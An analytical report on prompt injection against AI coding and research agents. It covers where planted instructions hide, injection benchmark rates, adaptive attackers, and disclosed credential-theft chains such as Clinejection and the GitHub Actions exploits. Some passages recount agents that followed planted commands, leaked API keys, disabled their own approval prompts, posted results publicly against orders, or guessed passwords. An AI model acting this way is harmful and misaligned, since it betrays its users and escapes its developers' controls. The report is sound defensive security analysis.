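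The 0DIN repository started with setup notes and a script that nobody had run, and the agent turned them into running code by following the notes. Planted text doesn't always work, though. In another test, NVIDIA found that the coding tool Cursor blocked a command planted in a GitHub issue but installed a malicious package from a pull request. So OpenAI's reply is a reasonable answer to the attack NVIDIA reported, but it doesn't cover attacks in which the attacker's code first runs because the agent follows planted instructions.

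### Web pages, papers and datasets

Anyone can publish a web page, and uploading a paper or dataset to a public host isn't much harder. Research agents are the most likely to read this material, since they search for documentation, compare methods and look for known bugs. OpenAI's long-running model had been reading a public contest's instructions on GitHub when it posted its results there against orders.

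Planted text is about as common on the web as on GitHub. Khodayari and colleagues found about 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly 13 per million pages, according to Nakibly and Babo. Most were attempts to disrupt AI tools or protect content, so they posed little direct threat to an AI developer. A paper can also hide text, since an agent that extracts the words from a PDF may receive white lettering that a human reader would not notice.

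Existing safeguards are most likely to apply to text that arrives from the web. Harnesses often notify the user of a fetch, and developers train models to give fetched content the lowest priority. But this protection can disappear once the agent saves a fetched page to the project folder, because in a later session it may read the page with the same tool it uses for the company's own code.

Datasets and model cards (the description pages that accompany published models) raise the same problem on a larger scale. An agent that prepares training data opens samples to check their format and reads the card to learn how to load the files. Nobody can review millions of examples by hand before an agent reads them. Some datasets legitimately contain prompt injections, which developers use to train and test their models' resistance. No AI developer appears to have described how its agents handle these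 files.

A dataset can also do harm without an agent reading it. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, who work on security at Microsoft, discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. The weakness then comes from the model's training, so no planted text needs to reach the agent at the time of the attack. This matters for AI developers because their internal agents generally run on models they trained themselves.

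### Connected tools

Agents increasingly connect to services that track errors, manage tasks or search documents, and outsiders can write to some of these services. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports on an attack that the security company Tenet Security devised. It uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use Sentry publish a key that lets visitors' browsers submit errors, so anyone else can submit them too.

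Tenet wrote false error reports that contained commands, and formatted them to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing a problem. When a developer asked an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through MCP and ran the commands with the developer's privileges. According to Tenet, agents did this even when instructed to ignore untrusted data, and at least 2,388 organisations had published keys that anyone could use to submit such reports. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from reporting a large number. Whatever the true count, the agent receives a genuine response from a service the company trusts and cannot tell who wrote the error inside it.

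Instructions can also be planted in the description that the model reads to learn what a connected tool does, because whoever runs the tool's server can edit that text. Maloyan and Namiot use the term "rug pull" for a publisher changing a tool's behaviour after the user has approved it. Microsoft has warned about the same danger, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path*. The name and summary that a user sees may stay the same while the text that guides the agent changes. This is harder for an outsider than filing an issue, since the company first has to install the attacker's tool or the attacker has to take over one the company already uses.

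### Copies inside the company

Only staff and their agents can normally write to a company's internal chat, but they often copy in text from outside. An engineer may paste a stranger's bug report or the output of a failing library. Support and security teams work from tickets that outsiders wrote. An agent that searches these records for the history of a problem will find the copied text under a colleague's name.

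Planted text can also persist in an agent's own notes. Some harnesses keep a memory, a file that carries information from one session to the next. If a hijacked agent saves an instruction there, later sessions may treat it as something the user wanted remembered. Lee and colleagues found only one agent whose memory an attacker could reach through the project folder. Two others kept theirs outside it, which stops an attacker from editing the file directly but may not stop a hijacked agent from saving a planted instruction there.

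Committed files spread further than memory does, because everyone who copies the repository receives them. A planted line in AGENTS.md could reach every colleague's agent until somebody removes it. Settings files carry a similar risk. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub's Copilot in which instructions in an issue led the agent to edit its own settings and turn off approval requests. The agent could then run commands from any later injection without asking the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

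Agents also leave messages for each other. In one project in the GitHub study, agents post a hidden note to claim a task, wait eight seconds and reread the thread to check whether another agent claimed it first. The rate of this coordination grew fivefold between June and September 2026. Anyone who can comment can type the same note, and in ten projects the notes recorded approvals or skipped checks. Nakibly and Babo didn't test whether the agents verify who posted a note, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real format. If an AI developer's agents coordinate similarly on internal systems, one hijacked agent could pass instructions to others that never read the planted text.

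Planted text tends to stay in place. On November 10, 2026, Nakibly and Babo rechecked the 43 attacks, and 34 still had their hidden text, including all three on OpenAI's and Anthropic's repositories. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the item. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text.

Cutting agents off from the public internet would stop them from opening a hostile web page, and it would probably have stopped the 0DIN script from fetching its command. It wouldn't remove planted text that is already in the company's systems. NVIDIA's library worked even with the agent's internet access turned off, because it had arrived with the project's other dependencies. A company that keeps internal copies of packages, papers and datasets will also copy any text planted in them.

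Copying also hides where the text came from. Nakibly and Babo recommend showing agents hidden text only if a project member wrote it. This is possible on GitHub, which records who posted each item. But when an engineer pastes an outsider's report into an internal ticket, the system records the engineer as the author, and the filter lets the text through. For the filter to work internally, a company would have to track the original source through every copy, summary and memory file.

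## How often models follow planted instructions

A model that reads planted instructions may ignore them, warn the user or follow them, and no single rate describes how often it follows them. In results that Anthropic published on September 1, 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.4% of attempts on a benchmark that used a fixed collection of attacks. The success rate was 91% on another benchmark, where the attacks came from a program that had trained on the test situations.

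### What a success rate measures

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Some testers count any command that resembles the planted one as a success, while others use a program to check whether the harmful action took place.

The number of attempts also matters. An attacker who can file hundreds of issues may need only one success, so even an attack that works once in a thousand tries may be enough. Many reports therefore give both the success rate for a single attempt and the rate of at least one success in 10, 15 or 100 attempts. Some also give the share of scenarios (test situations, each with its own task and attacker's goal) in which at least one attempt worked, which can be high even when most attempts fail.

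A fixed test reuses a prepared set of attacks, so it is easy to repeat on each new model. An adaptive attacker changes its text according to how the model responds. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security, because a model that resists familiar attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. Results also depend on whether the tester attacks the model alone or a whole product, which may scan incoming text and block suspicious actions.

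An agent could score well on resisting injections by abandoning its work whenever something looks odd. *CodeIPI*, a public test for coding agents, therefore also records whether the agent finished its task and whether it flagged the injection. If an agent flags an injection, the company's security team has a chance to remove the text before another agent reads it. The April 2026 version has only 35 samples with injections, so one failure changes the rate by almost three percentage points.

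### AIShellJack and the high rates of 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the 314-payload tests that Maloyan and Namiot summarise. The team's framework, AIShellJack, plants an instruction in a project's rules file, opens a coding editor, asks it to refactor the project and logs every command the editor runs. The payloads cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The team tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and let both run commands without approval.

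When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 67% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. Success rates for five combinations of editor and model on one project ranged from 83% for Cursor with automatic selection to 41% for Copilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Thirty-nine of the payloads sought credentials, and Cursor followed 68% of them on average. Instructions to search for unprotected credentials, such as in files or the command history, worked more than half the time in all five combinations. Extracting passwords stored by the operating system was less reliable, working in nine of nine cases with one combination and one of nine with another. Searching files is an ordinary part of a coding agent's work, which may be why models rarely refused.

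The team counted an attack as successful if the editor ran the malicious command, even if the command didn't achieve its full effect. In a manual check of 339 results, about 90% of the attacks counted as successful had fully carried out the intended action.

The setup favoured the attacker in other ways, since harnesses treat rules files as trusted and nobody had to approve commands. But the payloads were plain, and the team didn't adapt them to the model. In a smaller trial with 20 payloads, removing the framing that made the instruction seem compulsory cut successes from 15 to one or none. Changing the user's request made little difference, so an attacker may not need to know what an engineer will ask the agent to do.

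These editors and models are now old, but some recent tests still find high rates. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) made 696 malicious variants of six issues from two open-source projects and reported a success rate of 79%.

### Fixed attacks on newer models

Gray Swan, a security firm, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI models, and builds benchmarks from the attacks they submit. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic has since stopped reporting that benchmark because its models scored close to the maximum.

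Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, uses attacks that worked on several models. Gray Swan built it with British and American government institutes and with AI developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. The most resistant model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, where attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts. For most of the others, the rate was between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't exact, because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through public services that may have had extra safeguards.

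Fable 5.1 followed planted instructions less often in the coding scenarios (0.3% within 15 attempts) than when it operated a desktop through screenshots (4.1%). VentureBeat reported a much larger gap for the older Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment but had a 78.6% breach rate by the 200th attempt on a desktop.

A fixed benchmark also gets harder when its makers add new attacks. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% on an earlier edition to 4.8% on the one with 1,804 attacks. Between the two tests, Anthropic also began passing some of Opus 5's requests to an older model. It found that this didn't weaken the other models it checked on this benchmark, so the new attacks probably explain most of the increase.

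OpenAI reports the share of attacks resisted, so its results look quite different from attack success rates. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several indirect injection tests covering developer tools and browsing, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). On the earlier Gray Swan edition, single attempts against the same model succeeded 3.1% of the time, a similar result, but the success rate within 15 attempts was 20%. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's figures are 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

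Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, and described it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and Codex. It had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, which it left out of the results. It didn't show Anthropic the scenarios.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
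| Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models, without added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Codex's automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with full access | 19.03% |

If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% at 95% confidence. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to turn out alike, and counting each scenario only once raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to similar attacks. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode with a different attack in 10 of 15 runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

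### Defences at the level of the model

Developers train models on examples of injections and reward them for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI has automated part of this with GPT-Red, a model that learns to attack while other models learn to defend. Help Net Security explains that GPT-Red earns a reward when a defender fails, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its task. Without the reward for completion, a defender could learn to resist by refusing to work. OpenAI has trained every release since GPT-5.3 on these attacks. One technique GPT-Red discovered worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

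Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated many times. The variety of the attacks may therefore matter more than their number.

Training also teaches models an instruction hierarchy, which ranks fetched content below all other sources. This helps little with installation notes, which the user may well want the model to follow, or with text that the harness has ranked too high, such as a malicious rules file.

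Marking untrusted text helps the model apply the ranking. Microsoft combines its marking technique, spotlighting, with strengthened standing instructions and a detection service called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking works only if it covers the injected text, which it didn't in the Azure DevOps attack, and if the model takes the marking into account.

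Classifiers are separate programs that look for injections. Some read the text, and others, usually called probes, read the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing the text. Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes on web pages, files and tool output. When a probe detects a likely injection, the system adds a warning to the text the model reads. The model can still follow the injected instructions despite the warning, and it gets no warning if the probe misses the injection.

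These safeguards vary widely in quality. In late 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, it reported attack success rates of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

### What adaptive attackers did to the defences

Anthropic cites a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, *The attacker moves second*, on adaptive attacks that bypass published defences. Anthropic's own tests with Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan, show that good results can get much worse. Shade learns from its attempts and from human advice. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios using older Claude models, then let it attack newer Claude models 200 times in each scenario. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, which trained for longer on more varied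 attacks.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

The percentages are shares of all attempts. Probes cut the rate for Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 with probes, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40. Probes would make an attacker need more attempts, which increases the chance that someone notices, but they seldom stopped an attacker who kept trying.

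The figures for Fable 5.1 partly reflect the older Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests when Anthropic's classifiers suspect cyber misuse. In the stronger test, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests went to Opus 4.8, and all of the successful attacks came through that model. Anthropic reports that none of the 2,826 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. This is encouraging, but the classifiers may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so the result doesn't show how often Fable 5.1 would be hijacked without the classifiers. An internal agent running without them would have to handle every attack itself. The stronger attacker also succeeded directly against Opus 5 and Fable 5.

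Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, because a real attacker normally couldn't train on the exact situation it would attack. That is a fair reason not to expect a 91% success rate in practice. But the test does show that the low rates on fixed attacks don't come from a general ability to tell planted instructions from legitimate ones. If Opus 5 had that ability, more training for the attacker shouldn't have made such a large difference.

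OpenAI's results are consistent with this. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios outside its training set, it succeeded in 84% of them, while human testers succeeded in only a small share. It also extracted sensitive data from a Codex agent running the small model GPT-5.4 mini, in more cases than GPT-5.5 did when simply prompted to attack.

Both companies have responded by making strong attackers a regular part of development. OpenAI plans to train more powerful versions of GPT-Red, and Anthropic will use the stronger Shade as its main coding benchmark. But Anthropic writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

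### What a rate of 0.1% means at scale

If 10,000 agent runs read planted content and each has a 0.1% chance of following it, the expected number of hijacked runs is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. At 2.87%, the failure rate implied by OpenAI's indirect injection score for GPT-6 Sol, it would be 287. Both figures count only runs that read planted content, which may be a tiny share of a company's runs.

The chance of at least one hijack depends on whether the runs are independent, although the expected number is ten either way. If they are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. At the other extreme, if every run responds to the text identically, there is a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 are hijacked and a 99.9% chance that none are. An attacker who needs only one success would therefore much prefer independent runs. Planting many different texts instead of one would probably make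 the runs closer to independent.

The same calculation applies to repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table compares this chance with reported rates, including those for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The reported rates all come from Gray Swan tests, but not all from the same edition.

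| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported rate | Rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20% | 38% |

Rounding could explain the whole difference for Opus 4.7, since a true rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and give 5.8% over 100 independent attempts. It can't explain the difference for Opus 4.5, whose single-attempt rate is reported too precisely for that. Correlation between attempts is the more likely reason. A model may be weak in some scenarios and strong in others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times in one scenario will probably fail the next time too. An adaptive attacker can offset this by learning from failures. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can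 achieve, and estimates based on it can be too high or too low.

### What the benchmarks leave out

These tests cover public products or environments built for testing, but an AI developer's staff may use different harnesses, tools and permissions. Anthropic tested the public version of Fable 5.1 because most users will have that version.

Internal agents may also run on models that the public never gets. To test for dangerous abilities, developers make "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, and staff try out new models before training is complete. Anthropic describes an early snapshot of Opus 5 that guessed passwords after being accidentally logged out of a service, so unfinished models sometimes work with real accounts. The injection results for Fable 5.1 come from its final snapshot, and an earlier one might be more or less resistant.

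Liu and colleagues also tested only short tasks, giving each editor at most three minutes, whereas some internal agents work for hours and read far more outside text. Those agents may also lose track of their original instructions, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it posted its results publicly. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

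Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agents, and that repeated attempts may expose the attackers. Both points are reasonable, but an attacker can practise privately on a public product and use only the attack that works best. GPT-Red practised in a simulation before attacking a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. Some attackers also study their targets, as Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub.

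Indirect injection tests also don't cover planted text that a user pastes into the agent. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee asking for help and included a prompt to run in Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Claude's defences are meant to detect instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the instructions came from the user. Staff later shared the prompt on Slack. When someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, they added a tracer to the thread to show whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

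## From a hijacked agent to a stolen credential

Once a model follows a planted instruction, whether a credential leaks depends on the harness, which controls which commands run without approval, which files and environment variables the agent can read, and where its output goes. In 2026, security researchers exploited weaknesses in these controls to take credentials from coding agents made by several AI developers. Some of the attacks worked on a developer's own public repository.

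Nearly all of this work concerns GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. A project describes each automated job in a workflow file. When somebody opens an issue or a pull request, GitHub runs the job on a temporary machine called a runner. The runner usually holds a token for the repository and, if the job uses an AI agent, a key for the model provider's API. Microsoft points out that a public repository's workflow file is also public, so an attacker can study what the agent is allowed to do before planting a prompt injection.

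### How safe decisions combine

A harness may let an agent read files without approval and also post the agent's answer as a public comment. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they let anyone who can steer the agent publish a password stored in one of those files.

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, looked for combinations like this in repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using each company's default settings. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes the basic attack. Meged put shell commands into a tidy bug report in a pull request. The agent picked out the commands, the harness approved them as harmless, and the agent posted their output on the thread. On Anthropic's Claude Code repository, the attack yielded secrets from the CI pipeline. SC Media reports that the flaw could expose API tokens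 and let an attacker change the repository.

Several times, Anthropic fixed the flaw and paid a bounty, and Meged then found another way to get secrets out. From each fix, he could tell which actions Anthropic now treated as safe, and therefore where to look next. By the last round, the agent could leak secrets without posting anything or contacting the attacker's own server.

An advisory in GitLab's database credits Novee and describes a channel for leaking secrets that fits this account. Claude Code could fetch files from Hugging Face without approval, and Hugging Face counts fetches of certain files as downloads. A hijacked agent could encode a secret in its requests to an attacker's repository there, and the attacker could work out the secret from the download counts. Anthropic has since closed this channel.

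Meged says that the pipeline runs dozens of checks and that each of Anthropic's patches closed the hole he had reported. He describes prompt injection as "just the delivery mechanism". His criticism is that a harness labels an action safe early on, and later steps rely on the label without checking whether it still holds.

Google's and OpenAI's tools had related flaws. Meged configured Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, as Google's documentation recommends for untrusted text, and found that the harness failed to enforce one of the restrictions when it ran commands. Google's advisory rates the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex protects a list of file paths, but when several stages of a workflow share a folder, a later stage can treat what an earlier one wrote as trusted. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026)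 reports that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories, but Help Net Security specifies stolen secrets only for Anthropic's.

Harness decisions can also combine to leak a credential without an attacker. Claude Code saves commands a user has approved in a settings file in the project folder. If a command contains a password, the file does too, and a developer who publishes the folder as a software package may publish the file with it. The security firm Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and found the file in 428 of them. The file contained live credentials in 30 packages, as bdtechtalks reports in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*.

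### Who could start Anthropic's agent

By default, only people with write access to a repository can start Claude Code's GitHub action, which should keep a stranger's issue away from an agent with valuable permissions. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that the permission check also accepted any GitHub App, a program that acts on GitHub under its own identity. The check was written on the assumption that an administrator had installed the app, but anyone can create an app and use it to open an issue on a public repository that has never installed it.

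The planted issue looked like an error message. Claude treated this as a failure to read the issue and tried to recover by running the commands in the text. The harness allowed simple file-reading commands without approval, and on Linux one readable file lists a program's own environment variables. The agent also had permission to update issues, which is a normal part of sorting them, so it could write those variables into the public issue.

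The variables included credentials that let the job prove its identity to other services. An attacker could use them to ask Anthropic's server for the token that the Claude app uses on that repository. The token lets its holder change code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. RyotaK's post shows a test commit made through the flaw.

Anthropic's repository for the GitHub action ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action's code. The change would have spread to every project that used the action, including Anthropic's other repositories. RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

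Another of RyotaK's findings required no app. Anthropic had set its issue-triage workflow to accept issues from anyone, and had published an example with the same setting for others to copy. Anthropic warned in its documentation that the setting was risky and advised using it only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. But even a labelling job could leak its token, because the action posted a public summary of each run, and an attacker could write an issue that got the agent to include the token in the summary.

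That token could edit issues but couldn't change code. An attacker could still wait for a trusted developer to ask Claude for help in an issue, then use the token to rewrite the issue before the agent read it. The agent would mistake the attacker's text for the developer's and could then leak the identity credentials, which the attacker could use to change code.

Anthropic turned off the public summaries and restricted a GitHub command that could send data elsewhere. It also made the agent ignore issues edited after a run had started, and removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude Code launches. Fixes and new bypasses continued until April, and RyotaK received $4,800 in total. RyotaK has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system and still advises against letting strangers start these workflows.

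### Secrets that remained readable

An agent's own process can still hold secrets that have been removed from the programs it launches. Microsoft found that Claude Code's GitHub action ran shell commands in a sandbox without the secrets, but ran its file-reading tool in the main process. That tool could read the environment variables there, including the API key for Anthropic's models.

Microsoft tested this in its own laboratory repository by planting an instruction presented as a compliance review. The agent followed the instruction, reading the key and printing it in a slightly altered form. The alteration made Claude less likely to refuse and kept GitHub's scanner, which hides text that looks like a known type of key, from recognising it. Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and by May 5 Anthropic had blocked the tool from opening sensitive files of this kind.

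Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model probe the action from outside for an hour, and it found nothing. They found the flaw after giving the model the program's code and directing its search themselves. An attacker can do the same with any agent whose code is available, but has less information to search with if a company keeps its internal harness private.

Other researchers had already shown that agents from several companies would publish their own keys. In December 2025, Rein Daelman of Aikido Security described the general pattern and reported that it affected Google's Gemini CLI repository, which Google patched within four days. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack he called Comment and Control. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable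 to Prompt Injection*.

Guan's disclosure, reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), explains that the attacker used GitHub both to send instructions and to receive the stolen secrets, and so needed no server. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* recounts a demonstration in which Guan typed an instruction into a pull request's title and Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review posted its own API key as a comment. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* adds that the agent presented the output of its commands as a security finding. In the attack on Google's agent, the planted text imitated a trusted section of the prompt.

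Anthropic rated the flaw critical. All three vendors paid Guan bounties, but none published an advisory, according to VibeCodeHQ. A company that ran an older version of one of these agents may therefore not have heard about the problem from the vendor.

GitHub prevents some of these thefts by default because it withholds a repository's secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork, which is the submitter's own copy of the repository. But a project that wants an agent to review outsiders' work automatically may choose a different trigger that makes the secrets available.

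### When credential theft succeeds

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this type under realistic conditions. They created temporary GitHub repositories, ran real workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and checked what had leaked or changed. They tried eleven attacks, five of them on more than one agent. Of the 23 combinations of attack and agent, 15 succeeded with at least one model.

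| Attacker's aim | Combinations tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make a reviewer overlook a security flaw | 6 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 |

Success depended heavily on where the attacker put the text. Excluding attacks that targeted the owner's bill, six of nine models refused every instruction in a pull request or issue. But seven of the nine obeyed instructions in a rules file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The harness trusted such a file even when an outsider's unmerged pull request had just added it. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted these instructions, and the models that obeyed included Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the test.

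A theft also required several conditions at once. The agent had to start without a maintainer's approval, the credential had to be stored where the agent could reach it, the agent's permitted tools had to let it read the credential, and the attacker had to be able to see the agent's output. The credential is often within reach because the program that routinely copies the repository onto the runner also saves the repository token in a file there. A one-line change to the workflow stops the program from saving the token.

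Google's workflow already included that change, but the agent kept an API key in its main process. An instruction in a pull request never got a Gemini model to reveal the key, but the same instruction in a GEMINI.md file worked in all five runs. For this test, the team replaced Google's default trigger with the one that gives outsiders' pull requests access to secrets.

Removing any one condition can be enough to stop a theft. The team tested defences against the nine attacks that used pull requests. Not saving the repository token stopped three of them. Also restricting the agent's tools and deleting Markdown files from the copied repository left only two attacks that worked, and neither stole a credential. One got the reviewer to approve a bad change, and the other increased the cost of running the agent. With these defences, the agent could still complete four of the five ordinary review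 tasks.

The study also shows why a model's score on a simulated test can be misleading. The team tried 69 attack routes on real runners and compared the results with those from three simulated benchmarks. Fourteen routes worked on the real runners. AgentDojo missed ten of them, and the other two benchmarks missed all 14. The simulations didn't include the saved tokens and process files that the real attacks used.

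These results cover particular versions of the products, and the vendors may have changed the products since Isbarov and colleagues disclosed the flaws. The team ran each combination only five times per model, so a combination that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 43%. The problem could still affect many projects, since a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to the Claude Code action.

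### From an issue title to a tampered release

The most complete public example of an attack path from a planted issue to a tampered release involves Cline, a coding tool whose makers report five million installs. On December 21, 2025, the maintainers set up a Claude agent to triage new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger the agent, and it could run shell commands.

In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an issue title worded as a tool error could make the agent install an attacker's package. Installing the package ran the attacker's code. When Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, the agent complied every time.

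The agent had access to little of value, only an Anthropic API key and a token that could read code and edit issues. Cline kept its keys for publishing software in other workflows, including a nightly one. But the triage and nightly workflows shared the repository's GitHub cache, where workflows save downloaded components for reuse. Code running in the triage job could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine components, then save altered ones in their place. The nightly job would then load the altered components and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing keys.

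Those keys could also publish full releases. Two of the registries where Cline distributes its software tie a key to the publisher. npm ties it to the package, and Cline used the same package for nightly and full releases. The triage agent had no permission to publish, but an attacker could get that permission because the workflows shared a cache and the keys weren't limited to nightly releases.

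Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach Cline before publishing on February 9. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. However, it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page that staff checked showed no active tokens.

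On February 10, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every publishing key. On February 17, somebody used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release was the current version for about eight hours, and it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for.

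The release was certainly tampered with, but it isn't clear how the thief obtained the token. Khan found unusual failures in Cline's nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3, with signs of a tool he had published for attacking caches. He thinks the triage agent was the most obvious way in, but couldn't confirm it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states more firmly that the unknown actor exploited the same flaw. Neither Khan nor Rizwan identifies an issue that hijacked the agent, so prompt injection was likely used in the real theft, but this is unproven.

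The damage was small because whoever used the token made only one change. Rizwan reports that Cline's main program was unchanged from the previous release. The same access would have let an attacker send malicious code to everyone who installed the update. Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

### A theft at OpenAI without prompt injection

Attackers can steal credentials from developers' machines without hijacking an agent, as happened at OpenAI in May 2026. On May 11, a group called TeamPCP published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications, according to SecurityWeek. The packages carried a self-spreading program, or worm, called Mini Shai-Hulud, which infected two OpenAI employees' devices.

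The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) quotes OpenAI as having observed "unauthorized access and credential-focused exfiltration activity" in some internal code repositories that the two employees whose devices were hit could open. Open Source For You's *Malicious Open Source npm Packages Breach OpenAI Employee Devices* quotes OpenAI as saying that the attackers took only "limited credential material". OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

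The affected repositories also contained signing material, which lets a computer verify that a program really comes from OpenAI. VPN Central's *OpenAI says two employee devices were hit* reports that OpenAI began replacing its certificates and found no sign that anyone had misused the stolen credentials. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* reports that the company also ended active sessions and told Mac users to update their apps.

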